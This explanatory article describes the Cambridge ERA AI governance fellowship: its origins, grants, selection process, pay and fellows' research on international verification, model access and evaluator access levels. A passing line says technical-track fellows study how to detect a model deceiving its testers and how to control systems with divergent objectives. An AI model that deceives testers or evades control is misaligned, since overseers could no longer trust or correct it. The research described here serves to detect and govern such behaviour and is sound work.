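# The AI governance track of the ERA fellowship in Cambridge

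## Where the governance track came from and who pays for it

ERA is a non-profit organisation in Cambridge, England, that pays people to spend two months or a little longer researching the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its main programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, now takes in a cohort of researchers every winter and summer and divides them among three tracks: technical AI safety, AI governance and technical AI governance. The governance track is for people who study laws, companies and international agreements rather than AI models. Nandini Shiralkar founded the organisation in 2021 while studying engineering at the University of Cambridge, and ERA says it has since supported more than 200 researchers from over 30 countries. That count covers every track and programme, including fellows from earlier years who worked on nuclear security or climate change rather than AI.

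The ERA fellowship is a short paid research placement, unlike a university research fellowship, which is often a post of several years for someone with a doctorate. Each fellow chooses a question, works on it full time for eight to ten weeks, and hands in a piece of research. A mentor from outside ERA with relevant expertise advises on the content, and a research manager on ERA's staff helps with the project and with career plans. The fellowship doesn't lead to a degree or guarantee a job, but ERA now offers its top fellows funded positions of six months or more as Research Scholars.

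### The three tracks

According to ERA's *About the Fellowship* page, fellows on the technical track measure dangerous capabilities, study what goes on inside a model, and look for ways to control systems whose objectives may differ from those of the people running them. A typical question would be how a developer could detect that a model is deceiving its testers.

Governance fellows work on the institutions around AI models. ERA's list of topics includes the design of regulation, corporate governance, international coordination and "frontier safety frameworks". A frontier safety framework is a company's own written policy for handling the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. One question that fits the track is how a government can hold a company to a safety framework that the company wrote for itself.

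Technical AI governance covers the tools that rules depend on, such as audits, monitoring, technical standards and ways of using computer hardware to check what a developer is doing. ERA's own example is how regulators can identify systems that cross risk thresholds.

Roughly, a question moves from governance to technical governance when somebody has to build a way of measuring or checking something. Suppose a group of countries agrees to limit the computing power used to train any one model. Governance covers where to set the limit, who should sign and what should happen to a company that breaks it. Technical governance covers how an inspector could tell from the chips in a data centre that a company had broken the limit, without seeing the company's trade secrets.

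In practice the tracks overlap. ERA invites governance fellows to work on policy options for the "security & verification backbone" of frontier AI, which is closely related to hardware verification. ERA's *Our Fellows* page lists a project on evaluating frontier models for influence operations under technical governance, although evaluations are also one of the technical track's subjects. Any count of "governance fellows" therefore depends on whether it includes the technical governance fellows.

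### From a student project to an AI organisation

The fellowship predates both the name ERA and its focus on AI. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) started as a project at the university in April 2021. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. CERI wanted to make these risks better known and get more people researching them. Its flagship programme was a summer research fellowship, run by students and full-time organisers. Most of the fellows were students too, and ERA says undergraduates made up more than 60% of the 2022 cohort.

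In December 2022 Shiralkar announced that the fellowship would leave CERI and become a separate non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). CERI itself stayed on as a student group. The reason for changing the name was partly mundane. Organisations called CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI already existed, and the team was tired of explaining which one it was. When a reader regretted losing the prestige of the word "Cambridge", ERA added that the new name would leave it free to run a similar programme somewhere else. (Four years on, the fellowship is still in Cambridge.)

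The first summer under the new name ran from 3 July to 25 August 2023, for about 30 fellows. Nandini Shiralkar (2023), in *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*, set out six cause areas, each with its own research manager:

- AI governance
- technical AI safety
- biosecurity
- nuclear security
- climate change
- "miscellaneous and meta", for whatever did not fit elsewhere

Moritz von Knebel managed AI governance, so ERA had governance fellows before it became an AI organisation. In 2024 it dropped its other four areas, a change it now describes as shifting its focus to AI safety and governance.

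ERA announced that change in March 2024, when it opened applications for a fellowship running from 1 July to 23 August. It said it wanted to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology". Two of its former research managers questioned this rationale in the comments. ERA pointed people with other interests to a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago. For AI applicants, it suggested projects on four kinds of risk, taken from a 2023 report by the Center for AI Safety: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risk and rogue AIs. A race between developers and a failure inside one of them are at least as much governance problems as engineering ones, so the narrower programme still had plenty of room for people who do not write code.

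By its call for the 2025 fellowship, ERA listed technical AI governance as a separate area, one of three research areas. The first winter cohort ran for eight weeks, from 2 February to 27 March 2026, according to ERA's call for applications. The summer cohort that followed was ten weeks long, from 6 July to 11 September, according to the notice *ERA* from C2D3, a data science centre at the university. ERA says the next cohort will also last ten weeks, from 18 January to 26 March 2027, and applications have closed.

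Older descriptions of ERA as an eight-week summer programme for students are therefore out of date on its length and season, and largely on its audience. In its 2023 and 2024 calls, ERA said the fellowship would be most useful to students and people early in their careers. It now addresses researchers at any career stage and professionals from fields such as law, security and economics.

ERA has also expanded beyond the fellowship, going from one annual fellowship in 2025 to five or more programmes a year, according to its *Careers* page. One is a fellowship on biological risks that AI could make worse. It ran alongside the summer 2026 cohort, with the same start date and length according to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* listing. Another is a residency in frontier AI security, covering cybersecurity and hardware verification, which ERA advertised on Effective Altruism's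 *Opportunities Board* in July 2026. ERA also held the Technical AI Governance Forum in August 2025, with research centres at Oxford and Cambridge as partners. Of the 16 research managers ERA lists, only seven work on the ERA:AI Fellowship.

### The grants

Nearly all public information about ERA's funding concerns Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It recommended four grants for the fellowship over four years. It later reduced two of them, which is why sources differ on the amounts.

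| Award | Amount as first published | Later amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | $509,543 | no change found | CERI's summer research programme |
| January 2023 | £815,760 ($1,014,116) | £661,720 ($822,620) | Fellowship for students on existential risks |
| January 2024 | £809,000 ($1,015,101) | $832,814; amount in pounds unclear | Summer fellowship on risks from advanced AI |
| 2025 | £1,876,458 ($2,344,072) | no change found | Two fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance |

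Open Philanthropy gave the 2022 money to CERI, before ERA existed, under a call for projects that would grow the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future. Only the 2023 grant has a clear revision, from £815,760 on an earlier version of Open Philanthropy's grant page to £661,720 on the current version. The current page has a note that the amount changed in April 2025.

The published dollar amounts for the 2024 grant differ. The original figures, £809,000 and $1,015,101, are still in the *Existential Risk Alliance* entry of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy directed. They imply about $1.25 to the pound, a normal rate for the time. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy's own page still gave £809,000 but listed the dollar amount as $832,814. That implies $1.03 to the pound, and the pound was never that low in 2024. Somebody probably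 corrected the dollar figure but not the pound figure.

The 2024 grant fell from $1,015,101 to $832,814, but the corrected amount in pounds is unconfirmed. One reported figure, £611,738, is plausible because it matches the dollar amount at about $1.36 to the pound, close to the exchange rate in the middle of 2025. However, it does not appear on that version of the funder's page. Open Philanthropy kept the original exchange rate when it lowered the 2023 grant, and the same method would put the 2024 grant at about £664,000.

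Open Philanthropy gave no reason for either cut. In dollars, the award was reduced by 19% in 2023 and 18% in 2024. ERA may have spent less than it had asked for, but that is a guess.

The 2025 grant was nearly three times the reduced 2024 grant in dollars, mostly because ERA was doing more. Open Philanthropy recommended it for two fellowship programmes and the conference. These were probably the summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts and the forum, though the funder does not name them. Even if the conference had cost nothing, the grant would come to about £938,000 per fellowship, only 16% more than the £809,000 first announced for the single fellowship of 2024.

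At the latest dollar amounts, the four grants total about $4.5 million. In December 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* entry put ERA's funding from Open Philanthropy at roughly $1.75 million, citing the 2022 and 2023 grants, but those two totaled only $1.52 million even before the 2023 grant shrank.

There is no known 2026 grant to ERA, which seems odd because ERA ran more programmes that year than in any other. It may have carried over part of the 2025 money, received a grant that the funder has not published, or had another donor.

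Open Philanthropy filed its 2023 award under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, and its 2024 and 2025 awards under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". It was paying mainly for more people in the field. In contrast, ERA's call for the 2023 programme put reducing existential risk through research first, and called the fellows' own learning and the chance to test their fit for the work "a secondary goal". A summer that produced forgettable papers but several good careers would therefore be a success given the funder's aim, but less of a success given ERA's stated priorities.

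### A rough cost per fellow

ERA lists 28 fellows for 2024. A grant of £611,738 would come to about £21,800 per fellow, the £664,000 estimate to £23,700, and the original £809,000 to £28,900. Each fellow's pay was a small part of this, about £5,250 for the eight weeks at the salary ERA advertised. The programme also covered rooms at Emmanuel College, meals during working hours, visas and travel, and it needed staff.

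None of these figures is the cost of a governance fellow. The 28 people come from the whole cohort, and ERA doesn't publish its spending by track. A governance fellow could cost more or less than a technical one, since technical fellows may need expensive computing time and governance fellows may travel more to meet officials. The grant amount may also differ from what ERA spent on the summer programme, because some of the money may have paid for staff work outside the summer and other donors may have contributed.

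Other organisations also cover some of the costs. In 2023 ERA was a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and so operated under its legal status. Shiralkar also credits Rethink Priorities' staff with significant operational support. ERA was based at Meridian, a shared workspace in Cambridge, and Open Philanthropy recommended a separate £717,807 over three years for Meridian's events, office expenses and staff. If part of that money covered the cost of hosting ERA's fellows, the £21,800 figure is too low.

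## How fellows are chosen and supervised

Applicants to the governance track first answer short essay questions, which ERA expects to take about two hours. For the cohort starting in January 2027, ERA planned to interview roughly the top 20% of applicants in late September, then hold a shorter second interview in early October with those it liked best. ERA contacts applicants' references when it invites them to the second interview. In the winter 2026 round, that interview lasted 15 minutes, according to Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*. Fellows settle on a project and get a mentor only after ERA makes its offers.

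The only formal requirement is that fellows be 18 by the first day. ERA says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility above all else", which means showing how you reached a conclusion and admitting what you don't know. Research experience helps but isn't required. ERA planned to take 30 to 35 people for winter 2027, with 8 to 12 on a typical track. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists 12 people on the governance track, and its *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists seven, which is below that range.

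### What ERA learned from the 2023 applications

The best figures on competition for places are from 2023, when the fellowship still covered six subjects. *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023), by Oscar Delaney, then ERA's biosecurity research manager, reports 631 applications from 556 people. AI governance drew 167 applications, more than any other subject. ERA had planned for about 20 fellows but accepted 31 after interviewing 80 applicants, or 5% of all applications. Delaney doesn't say how many of the 31 were governance fellows, so the acceptance rate for governance may have been different.

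Each research manager interviewed applicants in their own subject for about half an hour, using a fixed list of questions. ERA weighted the written application and the interview five to three, and gave CVs very little weight. Scores weren't comparable between subjects, so staff used their judgement to decide how many places each subject should get.

The form was a problem. ERA had asked people to spend no more than two hours on it, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. Delaney called the two-hour limit unrealistic and a mistake. ERA gives the same estimate today. The form may well be shorter now, but an applicant who takes the estimate literally could be competing with people who spent a full day on their answers. (Length had been partly deliberate the year before: Shiralkar said the 2022 form was also meant to help applicants explore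 the field.)

Delaney defended the interviews by arguing that they changed the ranking of applicants considerably. A commenter, Joseph Lemien, pointed out a statistical problem with this argument, called range restriction. ERA interviewed only people who had done well on the form, and within such a narrow group the two scores will look weakly related even if they measure much the same thing, so the change in ranking could have been partly noise. ERA has since added a second interview.

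Some of the other lessons led to visible changes. Several under-18s had applied in 2023, and ERA now states the age limit clearly. OscarD also wanted an earlier process, to leave more time for visas and travel, and the winter 2027 deadline came four months before the start. But ERA announced that round on the Effective Altruism Forum only 13 days before the deadline, whereas the 2023 form was open for 22 days. ERA still reviews applications as they arrive, although in 2023 it had hoped to wait until the deadline and have one person mark all the answers to a given question, which would have made the scores more consistent.

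ERA also decided in 2023 not to ask applicants what they would do if rejected, because they would have a reason to make their alternatives sound worse. Delaney noted a drawback, since giving places to people without other good options might do more good. A strong applicant who already has an offer from a similar programme probably gains less from ERA than a slightly weaker one with no offers.

### From offer to final paper

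After accepting a place, a fellow works with ERA on the scope of the project, and a research manager looks for a mentor with the right expertise. Fellows can suggest mentors, but the research manager makes the final match and ERA doesn't guarantee a particular mentor.

The only detailed timetable is for the eight weeks of summer 2023, from nandini:

- **Week 1:** a research abstract, including an explanation of how the project would help reduce risk
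- **Week 5:** a midpoint presentation
- **Week 8:** a talk at the research symposium and the final piece of work

Fellows still present at a symposium and submit written work. A governance fellow might submit a policy brief or a working paper, and ERA doesn't require a journal article. The programme is now ten weeks long, so the mid-programme deadlines have probably moved, but ERA doesn't give new dates for them.

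Fellows spend most days at a shared office in Cambridge, working on their projects between workshops, calls and lunch together. ERA says it hosted more than 30 speakers and 15 workshops during the eight-week 2025 fellowship. It has also held a networking event with RAND's Technology and Security Policy Centre and an AI policy event at the House of Lords, but gives no date for either. The largest event was the August 2025 conference on technical AI governance in London. ERA says it lasted two days, but its *Technical AI Governance Forum* page lists only Saturday 16 August.

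Such events let governance fellows meet people who might use their research. Networking was a weak point in 2023. ERA ran 34 speaker events that summer, including a question session on AI governance with Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities and one with Sébastien Krier of DeepMind. It had planned to shift from talks to networking as the weeks went on, but mostly didn't, partly because August is a bad month for getting people together and partly because fellows wanted to get on with their research.

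Fellows' most common complaint about the events was late notice. One gave the events 9 out of 10 for quality and 2 for organisation. On average, fellows rated their gain in knowledge at 8.4 out of 10 but their gain in research skills at 7.1, and many wanted more training in methods. The workshops, the RAND event and the conference look like improvements on both counts, and a winter cohort also avoids August, but ERA hasn't published comparable scores for 2025.

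### Mentors and research managers

The mentor talks to the fellow for an hour a week, comments on the research, advises on whether and where to publish, and can introduce the fellow to other people in the field. The research manager sets goals for the week, spots plans that are too ambitious, comments on drafts, and steps in when a fellow and mentor aren't communicating well.

In its 2023 review of research management, ERA estimated that managers spent an hour a week meeting each fellow and half an hour preparing. Feedback, discussion of ideas and casual conversation could take up to three more hours per fellow. In September 2025, ERA's *Join the Team* advertised research manager jobs with up to 15 fellows each. At the 2023 rate, meetings and preparation for 15 fellows would take at least 22 hours a week, more than the 20 hours in the longest part-time contract on offer. The load should be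 much lighter in winter 2027 if the three current governance managers share 8 to 12 fellows, or about three or four each.

Most fellows in 2023 rated their managers highly, particularly for being available and quick with feedback, but most found their mentors considerably more useful on the content of the research. Some fellows disliked how junior the managers were. ERA thought this might be connected to a feeling that parts of the programme, such as urgent last-minute messages and the improvised way of approaching mentors, could have been more professional. One fellow felt that their manager wasn't very invested in the project. These findings come from an anonymous survey that most fellows answered, though ERA acknowledged that the less happy ones may have skipped it. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* includes twelve testimonials selected by ERA, all of them favourable.

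In December 2026, ERA listed three research managers for AI governance: Jacob Schaal, Christina Krawec and Jake Charnock. All three had been governance fellows in summer 2025. In technical governance, Jacob Davies likewise went from fellow in winter 2026 to research manager within the year.

ERA hasn't explained this pattern, so its advantages and drawbacks can only be inferred. Former fellows know where projects tend to stall and how little can be done in two months, and ERA has already seen them work. But they were fellows less than a year and a half ago, and some will have fewer contacts in government and less experience of judging other people's research than a senior manager would. Krawec is a partial exception, having worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the US Department of Defense. A strong mentor can make up for a manager's inexperience on the research itself, but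 that inexperience is harder to offset in selection, because ERA's managers also review applications and could favour people who think as they do.

### Pay, housing and extensions

ERA raised its pay sharply for winter 2027, but it also appears to have stopped providing housing.

| Cohort | Length | Total pay | Pay per week | Free housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 8 weeks | £4,800 | £600 | Yes, if in person |
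| Summer 2025 | 8 weeks | £5,250 | £656 | Yes |
| Winter 2026 | 8 weeks | £5,250 | £656 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | 10 weeks | about £6,560 | £656 | Yes |
| Winter 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000 | £1,000 | Probably not |

The totals before 2027 are calculated from annual salaries of £31,200 in 2023 and £34,125 afterwards. ERA's call for summer 2025 offered the higher rate and free housing. *Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2025) listed the same rate and shared housing for winter 2026, and *Cambridge ERA:AI Research Fellowship 2026 in the UK* (Opportunities for Youth, 2026) listed the same rate and free housing for summer 2026. The change therefore came with the 2027 cohort.

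ERA has contradicted itself about housing in 2027. In an August 2026 version of its home page, ERA promised to cover "lodging for the duration of the Fellowship", but in its FAQ it says that it neither provides nor guarantees accommodation and that it set the stipend with housing costs in mind. The FAQ is more likely to be right, because that version of the home page dates from before applications opened and ERA mentions housing in neither its announcement nor its current list of benefits.

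A fellow gets £344 more a week than in summer 2026 but has to find a room. Anyone whose rent is less than £344 a week is better off, before tax. People who already live in Cambridge gain the most, while someone arriving from abroad has to find a ten-week let. ERA still covers the other costs, such as travel and visas. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* offers £11,000 for a placement in London at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. GovAI sponsors three-month visas for it, so if the placement lasts about that long, ERA now pays slightly more per week.

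After the ten-week fellowship, ERA's best fellows can continue their research full time for at least six more months through the Research Scholars programme. ERA doesn't say how many scholars it takes, what it pays them or how it chooses them. ERA also offers some fellows short extensions, sometimes with extra money.

### The 2023 theory of change

During the 2023 fellowship, ERA published a theory of change, which is a written account of how a programme's activities should lead to its goal. The plan was to recruit promising people, train them through a research project, workshops and reading groups, introduce them to experts, and let them find out whether the work suited them. This was meant to lead more of them to go into research on existential risk and stay there. ERA listed eight assumptions behind the plan and its confidence in each.

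| Assumption | Confidence | ERA's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| There is demand for the fellowship | High | Talks with funders; over 600 applicants |
| ERA has the money, staff and facilities | High | Earlier fundraising and fellowships |
| Fellows are open to learning | High | At least 81% named learning as a top priority |
| Projects suit the fellows and represent the field | Medium | ERA matches mentors to each fellow |
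| Doing research helps people judge their fit | Medium | The previous year's survey; studies in other fields |
| Networking leads to collaboration | High | Fellows valued networking most; published studies |
| Researchers and policymakers will engage with fellows | Medium | The range of speakers ERA could attract |
| Fellows stay in the field afterwards | Low | Rough checks on earlier fellows |

ERA used "low" to mean that it had little evidence, not that it doubted the assumption. The high rating for networking seems too generous. Fellows said they valued meeting people, but that doesn't show they went on to work with them. The published studies do give the rating some support.

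ERA also named five ways the programme could fail. It rated three as moderate risks: the programme putting people off the field, fellows making too few useful connections, and fellows producing little relevant research. It thought the other two, poor skills training and low satisfaction, were unlikely. The end-of-summer survey gave some support to the concern about connections, and the score of 7.1 for research skills suggests that ERA slightly underestimated the risk of poor training.

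An impact consultant who commented on the plan ranked it in the top 10% of the more than 20 plans they had worked on. Their main criticism was that ERA hadn't identified which features of the fellowship would cause the results. For example, if fellows would do as well with a mentor and a salary but no office in Cambridge, ERA could support more people for the same money.

ERA itself raised two deeper problems. It left out the assumption that more and better research reduces existential risk, saying the question was too large for the post. That is a big omission for governance, because a policy paper changes nothing until an official or a company acts on it. ERA also worried that it might be "simply rationalising all positive outcomes", since it counted fellows as successes whether they stayed in the field or left for other valuable work, a standard by which a programme can hardly fail.

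ERA doesn't appear to have published a new theory of change since it narrowed its work to AI. Its current mission statement adds building institutions to the aims of supporting research and developing people, but includes no confidence levels or failure conditions. The 2023 theory of change focuses on beginners, so it doesn't fit some recent fellows well. The summer 2025 governance group, for example, included a former US diplomat and a lobbyist with more than eight years' experience of EU regulation.

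## What governance fellows have researched

ERA has named 37 governance fellows since 2024. It lists nine for 2024, 12 for summer 2025 and seven for winter 2026, and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* adds nine more. ERA gives project titles for every group except winter 2026, so there are 30 projects to sort by question. A few would fit in more than one row.

| Question | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
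|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, insurance and legal status | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Access to models | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| International agreements and verification | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chips and export controls | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| US and Chinese policy | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| EU implementation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misuse, incidents and emergencies | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A third of the 2024 group worked on making developers pay for harm. Ben Chancey studied strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage its product does even if it wasn't careless. Madeline Proctor looked at the American politics of such a rule, and Duncan McClements at how large punitive damages should be if developers had to carry insurance. (Insurance complicates the question, because a penalty that an insurer pays does less to deter the developer.)

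By summer 2025 interest had moved to China, which features in four of the 12 titles and none of the 2024 ones. Patrick Fitz, for example, surveyed Chinese efforts to build the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips. Other fellows that summer chose narrower practical questions. Antonia Juelich, who researches armed groups, studied how terrorists use AI, and Jan Króliński studied how the EU's AI Office shares its work with national authorities.

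Four of the nine summer 2026 projects concern incidents or manipulation. Bella Willhite asked who should find out when one lab's AI agents fail, and Anastasia Gnatenko worked on incident reporting in British public services. The count of nine is debatable because ERA lists Prakriti Bandhan under technical governance, while Bandhan's biography on the same page describes an "AI Governance fellow" working on when a company may accept a risk under EU rules.

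### Project titles and published papers

The titles on ERA's list show what fellows set out to study, but not whether they produced a paper. At least one of the nine governance projects from 2024 (Edward Kembery's) and at least two of the 12 from summer 2025 (Jake Charnock's and Jacob Schaal's) led to a public paper. Not all 21 projects were checked, so these figures are not publication rates. Some fellows may also have written policy briefs that never became public.

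ERA highlights nine pieces of research by fellows from 2023 and 2024, across all tracks. Seven are from 2024, but only two of those have an author from that year's governance track, Kembery in both cases. Fellows on other tracks wrote some of the governance papers, so the governance track contributed less to the selection than the number of those papers suggests.

### Agreements between countries

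Claire Dennis, an ERA fellow in 2023, and Jason Hausenloy wrote *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* for an AI advisory body that the United Nations had just announced (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023). Hausenloy worked at the United Nations University, which published the paper. A foundation model, such as GPT-4, is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

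At the time, people kept proposing to copy an existing international institution. Hausenloy and Dennis took four of them and found problems with each:

- **The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** inspects nuclear sites and has a long record of doing so. But countries have no agreed standards for AI that inspectors could check, and the agency deals with states rather than companies.
- **CERN**, the European physics laboratory, shows how countries can share expensive research. Running a laboratory isn't the same as governing a technology, though, and a central one could slow down safety research elsewhere.
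- **The International Civil Aviation Organization** gets countries to adopt the same standards. It rests on a treaty, which would be hard to negotiate for AI.
- **The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)** builds agreement among experts. It can't enforce anything, and AI may move faster than its reports.

Fellows who studied the UN's role in AI governance concluded that it should build norms and consensus rather than act as a technical regulator, because it had little technical expertise and a few American companies had most of the computing power and safety researchers. The UN could still press countries to adopt common risk assessments and model evaluations, help poorer countries take part, and open companies' safety plans to international scrutiny.

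However, the paper also makes a good case against relying on norms. It compares AI development to a tragedy of the commons. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so every company carries on even if all of them are worried. Hausenloy and Dennis conclude that self-regulation is insufficient and that only binding oversight would work, but norms aren't binding. They respond that building norms buys time for regulators to become more capable, but they also cite scientists who thought human-level AI might be only a few years away.

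A binding agreement would need a way to catch cheating. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) looked for methods that could detect unauthorised data centres and training runs. None of the four authors is on ERA's list of governance fellows. Tom Reed was on the technical governance track, where his official project was about making language models more faithful by having them run code. Jack William Miller was on the technical safety track. Akash Wasil, the lead author, gave ERA as an affiliation but isn't on its list of 2024 fellows, and Peter Barnett was independent.

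They sorted ten methods by whose cooperation each one needs.

| Cooperation needed | Methods | One way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| None | Satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Build underground and pump the heat into a lake |
| The suspected country's | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hide hardware or doctor the logs |
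| Chip-making countries' | Tracking chips' locations, automatic reports of forbidden uses | Alter the chip's software or fake its location |

Data-centre inspections are the easiest to picture. Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10²⁵ operations, which is roughly what the largest models of 2024 needed, and a country declares a data centre with 10,000 chips. Using the checks that Wasil and colleagues list, an inspection could go like this:

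1. Inspectors read the identifier on each chip and compare it with the declared inventory.
2. They check that every chip is an approved model and look for tampering.
3. They add up the site's computing power and compare it with the permitted maximum.
4. They read the chips' activity logs to see whether the chips ran only licensed code.
5. They compare those logs with the company's records of large training runs.

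Counting the chips shows only what the data centre could do. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of its capacity, the site performs 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and reaches the limit in about 29 days. But the company could have spent those 29 days answering customers' questions, which the agreement allows. To tell the difference, inspectors need chips with logs that nobody can fake. The paper acknowledges that inspections will probably depend on special hardware for this, which the advanced chips already in circulation don't have.

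The precedents come mostly from arms control. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, and the IAEA puts numbered seals on nuclear material so that inspectors can see if anyone has moved it. Chemical weapons inspectors can visit at short notice when they suspect a violation. These are useful models for counting chips but less useful for checking what the chips did, because a warhead's purpose stays the same between visits, while a company can switch a chip from permitted to forbidden work in moments.

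The paper's main weakness is that it is a catalogue. It doesn't estimate how likely any method is to catch a violation, alone or in combination, and it leaves enforcement to future work. Wasil and colleagues say themselves that their search wasn't systematic. (Even the number of methods is uncertain: the text has ten and a figure has 12, apparently because the figure adds intelligence services and splits chip-based reporting in two.)

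Three months later, Scher and Thiergart agreed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that many of the ideal technical tools weren't ready. They were more hopeful about doing without them, arguing that greater physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. That would help if the main obstacle is engineering, but not much if countries refuse to let inspectors in.

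Two governance fellows chose closely related projects in summer 2025. Christina Krawec, who had worked at the IAEA, set out to match its verification tools to problems in AI governance. Liam Epstein's project was about extending *qui tam* law to export controls. Such a law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so an employee who knew that a company was smuggling chips would have a financial reason to report it. Wasil and colleagues describe rewards in finance, where the US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting sanctions. Three people shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customers' cash at Merrill Lynch.

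### Who gets access to a model

A company can let customers chat with a model, fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), or download it. The risks of these options differ a lot. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be able to remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the file back.

Kembery and Reed (2024) argued in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that companies were making decisions about access to their models case by case and without much evidence. For instance, OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

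They proposed that each company publish a "Responsible Access Policy". The policy would centre on a grid with four kinds of access (chat, ordinary programming access, fine-tuning and download) and four groups of users (governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public). The company would rate each of the 16 combinations as safe and beneficial, uncertain, or too risky.

For example, before letting the public fine-tune a model, a company would test what the model can do after fine-tuning, including how easily someone can remove its safeguards. It would then consider the skills, time and money that members of the public have, and compare the result with a standard it had committed to in advance. If the evidence were unclear, it could run a closely monitored trial. It would also state what would make it withdraw access later. Companies can't withdraw access to a model that people have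 downloaded, so Kembery and Reed wanted them to be especially cautious about allowing downloads.

Restricting access also has drawbacks. Outside researchers may find fewer safety problems, useful products may never appear, and a few companies gain more power over advanced AI. The proposal improves on a simple argument for or against open models because it lets a company give auditors broad access and limit everyone else's.

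The ratings in the paper's example grid are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't say where the thresholds should be, so companies would have to make the hardest decision themselves. Kembery and Reed acknowledge that a company may prefer wider access because it brings in more paying customers, and that a badly run policy could reduce support for legislation. Publishing the procedure would make it easier for outsiders to complain, but nobody could force a company to follow it.

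By summer 2025 the EU had a code of practice for general-purpose AI that calls on companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. Jake Charnock worked on this problem in a project titled "Mandating scalable structured access for frontier models". The resulting paper, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), proposes a common vocabulary rather than a mandate. One co-author, Kyle O'Brien, was on ERA's technical safety track in summer 2025.

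The paper separates three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. It then defines three access levels and matches each to a phrase in the EU code.

| Level | Access and information | When it might be enough | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers; minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
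| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal signals and fine-tune the model; substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internals; comprehensive information | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results | "More innovative" processes |

The level of access affects what an evaluator can detect. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator with black-box access who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words to estimate the risk with far fewer attempts. White-box access can also reveal hidden behaviour that no reasonable number of questions would bring out.

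According to Charnock and colleagues, information and time also matter, though they can't fully make up for shallow access. The information a company provides might range from a list of topics excluded from the training data to its full internal test reports. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

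Deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. The paper suggests keeping the weights on the developer's own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, and logging what they do, as other industries do with auditors. It concludes that these measures can probably control the risks, but it argues by analogy and doesn't test them on a frontier model.

The way the paper matches its access levels to the EU code is a bigger problem. The match is the authors' own interpretation, and it pairs the lowest level of access with "best practice", probably because companies commonly give black-box access now. The code allows any of its three standards to count as appropriate, so a company could cite the paper to defend giving the least access, even though much of the paper explains why that access is inadequate. Clearer terms would still help evaluators show exactly what a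 company had withheld.

### Which jobs AI could automate

Unlike the other projects, Jacob Schaal's is about the labour market rather than rules for developers. Economists have several indices of how exposed each occupation is to AI, but older ones hardly agree with newer ones, partly because each measures what AI could do when the index was built. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) tried to build one that would go out of date more slowly. Nandini Shiralkar was the project's research manager.

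The index starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. Almost everyone can walk across a cluttered room, an ability that evolved over a very long time, while people vary enormously at mathematics. Schaal therefore treated large differences in human performance as a sign that AI could do a task. The other three factors were how much training data exists, how much the task depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and whether the human brain has a built-in advantage.

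Three AI models gave each of over 19,000 tasks from a US government database a score from 0 to 2 on each factor. Schaal averaged each task's scores across the factors and models, then averaged the task scores in each occupation, counting core tasks twice. An occupation with one core task at 1.5 and one minor task at 0.75 would score (2 × 1.5 + 0.75) ÷ 3, or 1.25.

Schaal found that management, science and technical jobs were the most exposed to AI, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs the least. Exposure tended to rise with wages. Schaal suggests that this could reduce wage inequality if AI replaces workers rather than helping them, but that well-paid voters with more to lose might turn against the technology.

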